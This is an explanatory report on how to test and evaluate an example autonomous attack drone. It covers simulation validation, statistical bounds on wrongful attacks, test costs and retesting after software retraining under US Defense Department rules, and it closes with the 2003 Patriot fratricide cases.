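In a *hardware-in-the-loop* simulation, the drone's own computer sits on a bench and receives artificial images and navigation signals. This can expose faults that would not appear on an ordinary computer, such as a processor that overheats and starts skipping frames. But if the images arrive by cable, the test does not cover the lens or any mud on it. Testers can also include people in the simulation, for example by having a crew at a real console supervise 12 simulated drones and counting how many staged errors the crew stops.

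The most elaborate form is a *live, virtual, constructive* exercise. Live forces are real people using real equipment, virtual forces are real people using simulated equipment, and constructive forces are generated entirely by computer. A real drone might fly over a field containing three real trucks while soldiers in simulators drive the enemy's tanks and a computer adds 50 more trucks. The Department of Defense requires its testers to combine live and simulated systems in this way, partly so they can explore failures and degraded states safely.

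What a trial with simulated trucks can test depends on where the trucks enter the drone's software. The easy way is to send the tracking software a truck's position. This is enough to test whether two drones coordinate properly or whether an abort command works, but it skips the perception model, so it can't show whether the drone would mistake the truck for a tank. To test that, the range computers have to add the truck to the live camera images, with the right light and shadows, while the drone is moving.

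### Verification, validation and accreditation

Engineers *verify* a simulation by checking that it does what its designers meant it to do. They *validate* it by checking that it matches the real world closely enough for its purpose. *Accreditation* is an official decision that it may be used for that purpose. The rules for American operational and live fire testing are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), which covers any simulation whose results stand in for live data that the tests would otherwise need. For the example drone, the process might go as follows:

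1. The operational test agency, which runs the operational tests, states what the simulation is for and how much error it will accept. It might want to predict how the drone treats trucks on farmland by day, with the simulated score for each truck within 0.05 of the real one at least 95% of the time.
2. The manager of the simulation lists the quantities to compare and the conditions to vary. The list must also name conditions that nobody will vary but that could change the results, such as the age of the camera.
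3. Engineers verify the program, for instance by checking that a truck 800 metres away fills the right number of pixels.
4. The team predicts the results of a set of live flights, flies them in matching conditions, and compares. It spreads the flights over as much of the operating envelope as it can, and works out beforehand how many it needs.
5. Engineers correct the simulation where it was wrong, then make new predictions for new flights.
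6. The agency accredits the simulation for the conditions in which the team has validated it.

The department does not let a team validate a simulation with the data used to create, fit or train it. If engineers adjust the simulated haze until the scores match those from 40 flights, the match is very weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, and the 41st flight is the first real check. For programmes under DOT&E's oversight, a simulation must be accredited before the runs that count towards the evaluation, unless DOT&E grants a waiver.

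Teams often want results for conditions in which they have no live data. The Department of Defense suggests comparing the simulation with a more detailed one, testing how sensitive it is to its assumptions, or asking experts to review it, but warns that missing live data may rule out accrediting the simulation for those conditions. It allows extrapolation from physical laws and other well-established knowledge. This is a reasonable way to estimate how far fragments fly on a cold day, but no law predicts how a perception model trained on summer footage will score a snow-covered truck.

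When live data are scarce, the department also allows a team to validate a simulation piece by piece, including the connections between the pieces. Under DOT&E guidance, the validity of the whole simulation matters more than that of its parts. Accurate models of the camera and the airframe can still produce wrong results together if neither includes the vibration that blurs the image at low speed.

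### The X-62A flights

The best-known American comparison of simulated and live autonomy comes from Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. AI software learned dogfighting in simulation and then flew the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. Four teams supplied algorithms for the first flights, and a safety pilot stayed on board to take over if anything went wrong (DARPA 2023). The flights were mixed tests of the kind described above, with a real aircraft but simulated opponents and weapons.

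Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said in a statement reprinted by Defence Connect that the teams had no major problems but did see "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not quantify. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and the last stage pitted it against a live aircraft. Over those flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft is based.

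The flights are good evidence that a team can find the gap between simulation and reality and respond to it quickly. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team can fly an AI agent, update it using the flight data, and fly the new version within hours. The flights are much weaker evidence about reliability. The team changed nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight on average, so few versions can have flown often. The flights also didn't test for unintended engagements, since nobody released a weapon and the software didn't have to distinguish an enemy from bystanders. Even if they had tested for them, 21 flights without an error could rule out only an error rate above about 13% per flight.

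### Importance sampling

A failure that is rare in real life is also rare in a realistic simulation, so most simulated encounters are easy ones that add little. *Importance sampling* draws the difficult encounters more often than they really occur, then gives each result less weight to compensate. If f(x) is the probability of encounter x in the operational profile and q(x) is the probability that the simulation draws it, the estimated failure rate after N runs is:

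p̂ = (1/N) × [I(x₁)f(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + I(x_N)f(x_N)/q(x_N)]

I(x) is 1 if the drone makes a wrongful attack in encounter x and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio f/q is the weight.

In the simulation, let the drone attack 1 in 10 trucks that are under a tarpaulin in haze, and no others. Such trucks make up 1 in 1,000 real encounters, so the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. If the team draws 10,000 encounters at random, it should expect one wrongful attack, and it has a 37% chance of seeing none. Instead, it can make half of the encounters the difficult kind:

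| Encounter | Share in real use | Share in simulation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck under a tarpaulin, in haze | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 |
| All others | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 |

Now the team should see about 500 wrongful attacks among the 5,000 difficult encounters. The estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is again 1 in 10,000, but with a standard error of only about 4%. Random sampling would need more than 5 million runs to be as precise.

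The method works this well only because the team already knew where the drone fails. Suppose the drone also attacks 1 in 5,000 ordinary trucks, and nobody suspects it. The true rate is then 3 in 10,000. There is a 37% chance that none of the 5,000 ordinary encounters includes such an attack, in which case the team will report 1 in 10,000, a third of the true rate, with a misleadingly small standard error. If one such attack does occur, its large weight roughly triples the estimate. Weighting also cannot account for failures in kinds of encounters that the simulation never draws.

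### Searching for failures

When the team doesn't know where the drone fails, it can use the results of each round of tests to choose the next. An adaptive search might begin with 1,000 random encounters and find the trucks that scored closest to the attack threshold. It then varies the sun, the haze and the shape of the load in those encounters, keeps the variations that raise the score, and repeats until some trucks cross the threshold.

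The choice of simulator affects how many failures a search finds. *SimFusion* (2026) compared ways of searching for failures in two pieces of self-driving software, using a fast, crude simulator and a slower, more realistic one. Searches using only the crude simulator ran the most tests but found the fewest failures. Searches that also used a surrogate, a quick approximate model that helps choose the tests, ran about as many tests and found up to 12 times as many failures. The *SimFusion* method, a way of choosing when to use each simulator, found 17% more failures than random switching in one piece of software and 22% more in the other.

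A targeted search doesn't always beat random testing. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for a self-driving car with a single fault. If the fault is equally easy to trigger in every type of scenario, targeted testing is better only when each targeted test is more likely to trigger it than a random one. Targeted testing can do worse when the fault occurs in ordinary conditions. To apply the paper's model to the drone, suppose a fault causes a wrongful attack in an average of 1 in 1,000 encounters, but only in clear daylight, which makes up 80% of real use. A team that divides 1,000 simulated encounters equally among 20 types of conditions runs only 50 in clear daylight and has a 94% chance of missing the fault. With 1,000 random encounters, the chance of missing it is 37%.

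To estimate a failure rate from the failures a search finds, the team has to weight them by importance sampling, which requires knowing, at least approximately, how likely the search was to try each encounter. But even if the simulation is poor, the team can use a failure, though not a success, by parking a similar truck on the range and seeing whether the real drone attacks it.

### Why a million clean runs are not enough

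If the drone completes a million random simulated encounters without a wrongful attack, then by the rule of three its error rate *in the simulation* is at most about 3 in a million. But the army wants to know the error rate over a real road, where that limit may not hold.

Zhao and colleagues split the gap between a simulated estimate and a live one into three parts:

- the difference between the simulated estimate and the true rate in the simulation, which shrinks with more simulated runs;
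- the difference between the true rate in the simulation and the true rate in the real world, which is the simulation's bias;
- the difference between the true rate in the real world and the live estimate, which shrinks with more live trials.

Running the simulation more times does not reduce its bias. If the simulator's library contains 200 trucks and none has a tarpaulin, then in a million runs the drone passes each of those trucks 5,000 times. If 1 real truck in 1,000 has a tarpaulin that always fools the drone, and nothing else fools it, the simulated error rate will be zero when the real rate is 1 in 1,000.

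The live trials are what limit the bias. Say the team has 3,000 independent live encounters and has reproduced each one in the simulation, with no wrongful attack in either. That puts a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the share of encounters in which the real drone would attack and the simulated one wouldn't. The real error rate can't be higher than the simulated rate plus this share, so the bound is:

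3 in 1,000,000 + 1 in 1,000 ≈ 1 in 1,000

The live trials alone gave that bound. The sum is slightly worse, and confidence in it is lower because either of its two parts could be wrong. It also holds only for the conditions in which the team made the comparison. If all 3,000 live encounters took place by day, the bias at night could be any size.

Simulated and real results can look close and still fail a formal test of agreement. Zhao and colleagues propose such a test and illustrate it with invented figures for a self-driving car, which has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The test requires 95% confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, and the simulation fails with 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%, and the simulation passes only after its engineers improve it.

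That works because near misses are fairly common, but a tolerance of 2 percentage points would be useless for a drone whose error rate should be well under 0.1%. Zhao and colleagues also warn that when failures are rare, a small live sample will usually contain none, so a simulation that wrongly produces no failures will pass. They conclude that passing the test can't prove a simulation faithful, and that an assessor also needs evidence about the simulation's physical models and how carefully its developers built it.

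### Combining simulated and live results

Simulation can reduce the number of live trials if it predicts how individual trials turn out. Robotics and self-driving researchers have developed a way to use this. They run some trials both live and in simulation, add many simulated trials with no live counterpart, and calculate:

combined estimate = average of the simulated results + average of (live − simulated) in the pairs

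The second term corrects the simulation's bias. When the simulated and live results rise and fall together, the corrections are similar, so a few pairs are enough to estimate their average precisely.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, tried a version of this at NVIDIA. They had recordings of a self-driving car in 138 intersection events and used them to rebuild the same events in simulation. They added 781 events that were only simulated, and estimated the car's average distance from the nearest other vehicle. The live and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 real events, nearly six times as many as they had. With a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the basic method did not reduce the number of live trials needed.

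Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, got smaller savings when testing a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen objects. With 60 paired trials, they saved over 25% of the live trials when the correlation was 0.72, over 20% when it was 0.59, and none when it was about zero. They also added up to 50,000 simulated trials, but their main method stopped improving within the first 5,000 because by then nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

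Later work extends the idea. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of paired correction for delicate robotic tasks. *X4Val* (2026) describes a method for estimating how well driving software will perform in a new area, Germany, after only limited testing there. An army faces a similar problem when it sends a drone to a new region. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) defines the general problem to include the probability of failure as well as average performance.

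The variance formula that Luo and colleagues derive gives a rough estimate of how much simulation could add to the drone's live trials. In the earlier example, the drone attacked 20 of 1,000 trucks at dusk or night. If a simulation of the same encounters also produces 20 wrongful attacks, 16 of them on the same trucks, the correlation between live and simulated results is about 0.8. Adding 100,000 more simulated encounters would then make the estimate about as precise as one from 2,700 live encounters alone. Further simulation would add almost nothing.

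In clear daylight, the drone attacked 1 truck in 1,000. The correlation then depends on whether the simulation reproduces that single attack, and with no attacks it could not be calculated. The team could compare the trucks' scores instead, since every truck has one. But Luo and colleagues stress that their method estimates averages, which may hide rare, dangerous cases. The average score could be 0.3 whether no trucks or 1 in 1,000 scored above the attack threshold of 0.90. The method is therefore more useful in conditions where the drone often fails than in those where the army hopes to show that it almost never does.

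### How far to rely on simulation

The strongest argument for simulation is that some conditions can't acceptably be tested live. Testers will not fly an armed drone over a real crowd, and few armies can obtain a company of the enemy's newest tanks. The Department of Defense accepts simulation for both reasons, and for scenarios too large to stage. Simulation also lets a team change one condition at a time. If a simulated drone mistakenly attacks a tarpaulin-covered truck in haze, the team can rerun the encounter without the haze, then without the tarpaulin, to see which one affected the drone's decision.

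The main argument against using simulation is that the drone's most important errors are recognition errors, which depend on fine visual details that a simulation may get wrong. Developers may also unintentionally make the simulation easier than reality. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until their robot performed as well as possible. This is harmless in their study because the paired live trials correct for it, but in a weapons programme with few live trials, the same practice would make the drone look safer than it is. A simulated enemy is also limited to the tricks its programmers thought of.

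One kind of simulation error is also more dangerous than the other. If the simulated drone attacks a truck that the real one would leave alone, the team wastes an afternoon on the range, but if it leaves alone a truck that the real one would attack, the mistake may go unnoticed until the drone is in use. It therefore makes sense to rely heavily on simulation to find faults and choose live trials, but much less to show that mistaken attacks are rare. The test report should list simulated and live encounters separately. Otherwise, a commander who reads that the drone completed 1,003,000 encounters without a wrongful attack will think the evidence is over 300 times stronger than the 3,000 live encounters can support.

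## Why the testing is expensive and has to be repeated

Each live firing that goes to plan destroys a drone, which the army has to replace. The programme also pays for the vehicles it wrecks, the land and airspace it closes, and the people who analyse the results. Cheaper drones reduce only the first of these costs, and the programme has to pay most of the others again whenever the software changes.

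### What the money buys

A live firing usually uses up a target as well as the drone. An old tank stops looking like a tank after a hit or two, and convincing replacements are scarce. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for enough movable, high-fidelity shells of enemy air-defence vehicles, with the right coatings, reflectivity, camouflage and decoys. The drone's testers would want the same for tanks. Non-targets such as lorries are cheaper because they can be hired, but the team needs many different ones. Hiring 300 lorries for one day each gives far better evidence than hiring 12 for 25 days, though both come to 300 lorry-days.

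Range time is expensive partly because other programmes want it. During the drone's tests, nobody else can use the closed airspace. Many programmes also share some of a range's instruments, which can cost far more than any one programme could pay. In fiscal 2025, the US Missile Defense Agency received $530 million towards replacing two ageing ships that carry instruments for missile tests. According to DOT&E, that covers one ship, part of its radar and part of the second ship, and the replacements won't be fully operational until fiscal 2030 and 2031. Testing the drone doesn't require such a ship, but a programme that needs an instrument its range lacks may wait years for it.

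The army already pays the soldiers who play the opposing force, but 100 soldiers who spend two weeks hiding tanks from a drone lose that time for their own training. The test team can save money by joining an exercise that would happen anyway, but the exercise commander then decides where the tanks go and may not be interested in setting up the combinations the testers still need.

People also have to label the data. At ten frames per second, 600 half-hour dry runs produce 10.8 million images. If the team labels one image per second of flight and each takes 30 seconds, labeling takes 9,000 hours, or about five years for one person. The recorders on the vehicles can supply most of the labels automatically, leaving people to check the doubtful ones.

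### Pricing 40, 299 and 2,995 live firings

Real prices vary with the weapon, the range and the contract, so the figures here are invented round numbers. Let each drone cost $100,000 and each firing do $5,000 of damage to targets. A day on the range costs $60,000, a team of 40 costs another $40,000, and they manage four firings a day. Preparation and analysis cost $2 million however many drones the team fires. The three columns use numbers of firings from the earlier calculations, all without a failure:

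| | 40 firings | 299 firings | 2,995 firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Range days | 10 | 75 | 749 |
| Drones | $4.0m | $29.9m | $299.5m |
| Targets | $0.2m | $1.5m | $15.0m |
| Range and team | $1.0m | $7.5m | $74.9m |
| Preparation and analysis | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| **Total** | **$7.2m** | **$40.9m** | **$391.4m** |
| **Total if a drone costs $10,000** | **$3.6m** | **$14.0m** | **$121.8m** |

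With the cheaper drone, the largest programme costs 69% less, but the share spent on the range and the team rises from 19% to 61%. The team's speed then matters more than the drone's price, because ten firings a day instead of four would save about $45 million, while free drones would save $30 million.

Using cheap drones doesn't make the testing faster either. If the programme gets 150 range days a year and can do four firings on each, 2,995 firings take five years. By then the developers will have rewritten much of the software, and the enemy may have new tanks.

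Dry runs provide evidence about target selection at a much lower cost. At 20 flights a day, the 600 dry runs take 30 days and cost $3 million for the range and the team. That is about $1,000 per encounter with a non-target, compared with about $41,000 per live firing even with the cheap drone. A sensible programme would therefore do perhaps 40 live firings, to test only what dry runs can't, such as whether the fuse works. With these and the 600 dry runs, the cheap-drone programme costs about $6.6 million.

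### Shortages of ranges, staff and tools

More money wouldn't immediately buy more range days. DOT&E reports that American and enemy weapons reach far beyond the airspace of the open-air ranges, and that the ranges need help from aviation authorities and industry to expand and connect that airspace. For uncrewed systems, DOT&E wants permanent test areas where several can operate together, with dedicated radio frequencies and instruments to record their effects.

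In August 2023, the Pentagon's testing office reported that no range was ready to test fully autonomous or AI systems realistically, according to DiNardo (2024), in *Testing office moving toward portable testing kits for AI and autonomous systems*. The office turned to portable kits that could go to existing ranges. These kits are a reasonable way to supply recorders and computers, but they can't supply airspace or a village full of traffic.

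These shortages already affect test results. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged the testing in 26 evaluations and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. The evaluations covered ordinary weapons and office software, not just autonomous systems. The reasons testing fell short included limits on ranges and instruments, unvalidated simulations, and a lack of operational testing before early fielding.

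In a study of test ranges, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, proposed that the military council that approves requirements for new weapons should regularly consult DOT&E about how to test them and which facilities are missing. The study also proposed easier spending targets for the first two years of range modernisation projects, because these start slowly. Both proposals address the problem that a range takes longer to build than a drone, so the range will be late if nobody asks how to test a weapon until it exists.

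Trained testers are also in short supply. A 2023 National Academies study of AI testing for the US Air Force partly credited the service's present strength to its large body of trained testers and steady funding. In its 2025 annual report, DOT&E repeated its request from the previous report that the Pentagon hire and train more testers, especially in fields such as software engineering, data analysis and AI. It also said it planned to study which kinds of expertise are missing after recent cuts to the testing workforce, and reported that in August 2025 it had too few people to observe a cybersecurity assessment of the military's own office software.

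*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is mostly about tools and working habits. It recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, including shared models of the environment and the enemy, so that each programme doesn't build its own. That should save money, and a tank model that ten programmes use will get more scrutiny than one that a single contractor keeps to itself. But an error in the shared model, such as simulated tarpaulins that are too easy to tell from armour, would make all ten weapons test better than they should.

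CNAS also wants the contracts to require developers to say which parts of a system use AI that is hard to test, so that testers don't miss any. It recommends broader safety rules for tests of uncrewed aircraft, because a crash doesn't kill a pilot. These rules could make dry runs of the example drone cheaper, but they would do little to reduce the cost of live firings, where the exclusion zone protects people on the ground.

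### Which changes call for new tests

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate testing of any change made to an autonomous weapon after its first full operational test, to ensure that the change hasn't degraded critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must also look for new operating states and, if DOT&E directs them to, test each new or revised one.

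The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". In plain words, it is what the weapon is doing at a given moment, such as searching or attacking. A *state transition matrix* describes which states the weapon can move between. A simple one for the drone might be:

| From | To search | To track | To attack | To return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | yes | no | yes |
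| Track | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Attack | yes | no | – | no |
| Return | no | no | no | – |

The drone has to track a vehicle before attacking it, which lets the software observe the vehicle several more times and gives a supervising operator time to object. An update could let the drone attack at once if another drone has already tracked the vehicle. This would change only one cell of the matrix, the one for going straight from searching to attacking, from "no" to "yes". But the operator may lose the chance to abort, and the drone would rely on another drone's identification of the vehicle and on the link between them. Under the directive, a change to the matrix may require further operational testing of the whole system, and this change clearly should.

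A new state, such as circling while waiting for a second drone, requires tests tailored to it. It also adds a row and a column to the table, so it could trigger the whole-system rule. Under the directive, DOT&E decides whether that rule applies.

The two terms fit mode changes much better than they fit machine learning. When developers retrain the perception model, the drone still searches, tracks and attacks, so every "yes" and "no" in the matrix may stay the same, even though the drone could go from attacking 1 truck in 1,000 to attacking 1 in 100. Retraining would change the matrix if it held probabilities, but the directive refers only to the system's "ability" to move between states. The general rule about further changes still applies to a retrained model, but the more specific triggers may not. That is unfortunate, since retraining is the change most likely to affect whom the drone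 attacks.

The Department of Defense manual partly fills the gap. A test plan must state when, how and how often developers train the models, and what testing follows. The programme manager must also set criteria that trigger new operational or live fire testing after the weapon enters service. The manual doesn't prescribe these criteria. For the drone, they might include any retraining of the vehicle recogniser, a new camera, a new type of target, or a move to a region with unfamiliar vehicles.

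Retesting can conflict with another of the directive's requirements. Before fielding a weapon, the Department of Defense wants proof that it can be reprogrammed to correct unintended behaviour promptly. That is a good requirement, because an army that discovers its drone attacks a certain kind of bus needs a fix within days. But if retraining takes one night and testing takes 30 range days, the army must choose between using drones with a known fault, using drones with a barely tested fix, and grounding them all. Grounding them is safest for civilians, but perhaps not for the soldiers who were relying on them.

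Retesting can also take longer than the change seems to warrant. The F-35 fighter's newest computers run software adapted from the previous generation, with the same capabilities, yet DOT&E found the latest version unsuitable for dedicated operational testing in fiscal 2025. After a portable chemical weapons detector finished an operational test in August 2024, its makers changed the software to detect more and give fewer false alarms. DOT&E said it couldn't evaluate the detector accurately until the programme had retested those changes and some new hardware. Neither system is an autonomous weapon, but the detector's makers faced much the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as the drone's developers do.

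### What retraining does to earlier evidence

Suppose the developers add 500 pictures of snow-covered trucks to the training data and retrain the vehicle recogniser. Training can adjust every number in the model, so its behaviour in summer may change too. The 3,000 clean encounters were with the old version, so using them as evidence about the new one requires some assumption that links the two.

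The simplest approach is to repeat the 600 dry runs for each version, which costs $3 million and takes 30 range days. With monthly updates, that would cost $36 million and take 360 range days a year, but the programme has only 150 range days. A team that requires this will either update rarely or drop the requirement.

The team can also reuse part of the old evidence, starting by replaying the footage from the old dry runs through the new version. If the new version leaves all 3,000 non-targets alone, that is good evidence about recognition, provided that the developers never trained on the footage and didn't choose this version because it passed. But no replay is a guide if the new version would have flown a different path.

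The team then needs some fresh flights, and how many depends on what it is prepared to assume. Say an assessor was 95% sure that the old version attacked no more than 1 truck in 1,000, and is 80% sure that retraining did no harm. Treating these as independent, the assessor starts 76% sure of the new version. Suppose the assessor also assumes that if the new version is worse than 1 in 1,000, for whatever reason, it attacks at least 1 truck in 200. Then, in the worst case those beliefs allow, the confidence after n clean encounters is:

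0.76 × 0.999^n / (0.76 × 0.999^n + 0.24 × 0.995^n)

This gets the team back to 95% after 447 encounters instead of 2,995, at a cost of about $450,000. But if a bad version might attack as few as 1 truck in 500, the team needs about 1,790 encounters. If a bad version's attack rate could be only just above 1 in 1,000, no number of clean encounters is enough, because the good and bad versions would behave almost identically.

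The 80% also needs a source. The rule of thumb from the earlier section on priors gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80% after three retrainings known to be harmless, if the fourth is similar to them. It might be similar if it adds snow pictures, but probably isn't if it adds a new type of target.

The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a university study for the Pentagon, describes Bayesian methods and software that researchers are developing to combine results from contractor, developmental, live fire and operational tests. Similar methods could combine results from different versions of a drone. Analysts would have to state their assumptions explicitly, but those assumptions could still be wrong.

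The last option is to freeze the part that matters most for safety. The boundary monitor and the abort link are obvious candidates, since neither needs retraining. The team can also freeze the old recogniser and use it as a veto, so that the drone attacks only if the old and new models both identify armour. Given the same images, the new model can then prevent attacks on trucks but can't add any, so the old bound per encounter still holds, whether or not the two models' mistakes are independent.

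The veto has several limits:

- If the old model finds 95% of armour and the new one 97%, the pair will find between 92% and 95%.
- The drone can't learn to attack a new type of target, because the old model will veto it.
- If the update changes the camera settings or the flight path, the old model no longer sees what it saw in the tests.
- The veto is no better in snow than the old model was, so the old bound still doesn't cover snow.

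A veto therefore suits updates meant to reduce wrongful attacks. For a new target or a new sensor, the team should test from scratch. For most other retraining, it will probably have to reuse some evidence from earlier tests, and the report should state the assumptions this requires where a commander will see them.

### Regression testing

Whichever option the team chooses, it should repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has broken. The Department of Defense requires testers to automate this regression testing as far as possible. Each night, computers could run the newest version through the stored images, the simulated encounters and every case in which an earlier version mistook a truck for a target, so that a person has to review only the results that changed.

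A new version can make fewer errors overall but introduce serious new ones. Suppose the old version misclassifies 100 of 100,000 withheld truck images, and the new one fixes 40 of those errors but introduces 10 others. The total falls to 70, but if the 10 new errors all involve school buses, most commanders would want to know before accepting the new version. The test report should list new errors separately, even when the total falls.

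A regression suite becomes less informative with use, because developers see which cases fail and fix those failures. After 20 versions, a pass partly reflects their familiarity with the suite, so the team should keep adding cases that the developers haven't seen.

Live regression tests have to be small. Fifteen flights past five non-targets each give 75 encounters. If the weapon makes no errors, the team can rule out an error rate above about 4%. A test of this size would catch an update that badly damaged the recogniser, but it would probably miss one that raised the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200.

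### Watching the drone in service

The test evidence goes out of date even if nobody changes the software. The enemy may repaint its tanks, civilians may start fitting metal screens to their lorries, or the army may move from farmland to a port. Engineers use the term *drift* for this change, in which the data the model receives in use come to differ from the data it was trained and tested on.

The Department of Defense requires a system, before fielding, for monitoring changes in the environment, the data inputs and how troops use the weapon. Under the department's manual, testers must also make it possible to detect drift promptly and support safeguards such as automatic alerts and the ability to disengage the system or return to an earlier version.

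One way to detect drift is to monitor the scores. Suppose that in testing, 2% of the vehicles the drones left alone scored above 0.5 for resemblance to armour. In one week of use, the drones leave 1,000 vehicles alone and 40 score above 0.5. At the test rate there would be about 20, and rarely more than 30, so something has changed. Testers can detect this without knowing what the vehicles really were, but to find the cause, someone has to look at the pictures, because a dirty lens and a new kind of lorry could both raise the scores.

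Monitoring data on this type of drone is biased because the drones are destroyed when they attack, so only those that didn't attack return with full records. Unless each drone transmits its last images before impact, which jamming may prevent, the army will have the least data on the decisions it most needs to check. Another aircraft could film some of the attacks. If reviewers then examined 200 randomly chosen attacks and found no mistakes, they could put a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of attacks that were wrongful. This is a useful check on a drone in heavy use, but it could take a long time to accumulate 200 attacks.

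Going back to an earlier version helps after a bad update but not with drift, because the old version learned from even older data. If the enemy has changed its paint, the army has to narrow the operating envelope or ground the drones until a retrained model is ready, and that model has to go through the testing again.

### Frequent small tests or one large trial

Some people think the whole testing process is wrong for software that changes this quickly. In a Federal News Network interview about the National Academies' Air Force study, an Nvidia specialist described the military's current approach as "much more serial", with fixed milestones that take too long to adapt to changing operations. When it released its report, CNAS (2025) called for agile, iterative testing that keeps up with the technology. The report adds that testers, operators and developers should keep revising what they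 measure, because a model's technical scores may not match its performance in the field.

Small, frequent tests are good for finding faults. Twelve monthly trials of 250 encounters add up to the same 3,000 encounters as one trial at the end of the year, but they can reveal faults much sooner. If a fault makes the drone attack 1 truck in 50, the first monthly trial has a 99% chance of revealing it, and the developers can fix it in February instead of building on it until December. DOT&E and CNAS both argue that faults are much cheaper to correct when they are found early. Monthly trials also let the opposing force try a new trick each time.

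But small tests don't add up to a large one if the drone keeps changing. Each monthly version has only 250 clean encounters, which puts the bound at about 1.2%, and the team can't pool the 12 results without the assumptions described above. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations in fiscal 2025, DOT&E already had too little data from early testing and early fielding to fully judge how well the system worked.

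Another risk is that "agile" testing will mean less testing. At the launch of the CNAS report, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned against fielding systems as fast as possible for fear of losing to China. He said that such systems would turn out in battle not to work as intended, and that the enemy would try to counter them (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*).

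The two approaches work best in sequence. The drone's developers could run small, frequent tests while they are still changing it, then settle on one version and put it through the full 600 dry runs before it carries a warhead over a road with traffic. They would put later updates through regression tests and a few hundred new encounters, and repeat the full trial when the targets, the sensors or the place of use change. At the invented prices, one full trial and four partial ones a year would cost about $5 million and take about 50 range days, which is affordable if the tests reveal no serious fault.

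## What the record of existing weapons shows

The Patriot, an American air-defence system in service since 1984, shot down two friendly aircraft in the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war. American and British investigators published some of their findings, and an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s later described the results of its earlier tests. Few other weapons allow such a close comparison between test results and behaviour in combat.

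A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station. Its software labels each object the radar follows, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). In semi-automatic mode, the crew must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

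### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The crew checked it using *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft automatically answer a coded radio challenge, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. US Central Command investigators concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to a Pentagon news story, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

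The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They included:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure of a kind that gave no cockpit warning. It had passed a ground check, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered a single challenge during the mission.
- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes it needed to check for it.
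- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover models from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at another battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
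- Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

When the board said the battery was operating "autonomously", it meant that the battery lacked direct links to its headquarters. The crew did approve the shot. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) classes the system's mode as semi-autonomous and counts three independent failures: the classification, the IFF and the human check.

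The three protections were not fully independent, because one faulty power supply weakened all of them. The software classified the Tornado as a missile partly because it received no IFF reply, and the crew relied heavily on that classification. The Ministry of Defence board concluded that a reply to the encrypted challenge would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

### The F/A-18

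After the first shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, an Army psychologist, led the service's later study of how Patriot crews had performed.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, apparently because of radar interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. In Hawley's account, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile and instead found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

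Scharre treats that last step as a possibility, and the exact sequence may never be certain. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

The standby rule had introduced a new hazard, regardless of what the interceptor did at the end. When the system was in automatic mode with a target on the screen, switching it from standby to ready also switched it to attack, which should not happen. Commanders had adopted the rule in the middle of a war, so they probably had little time to test it.

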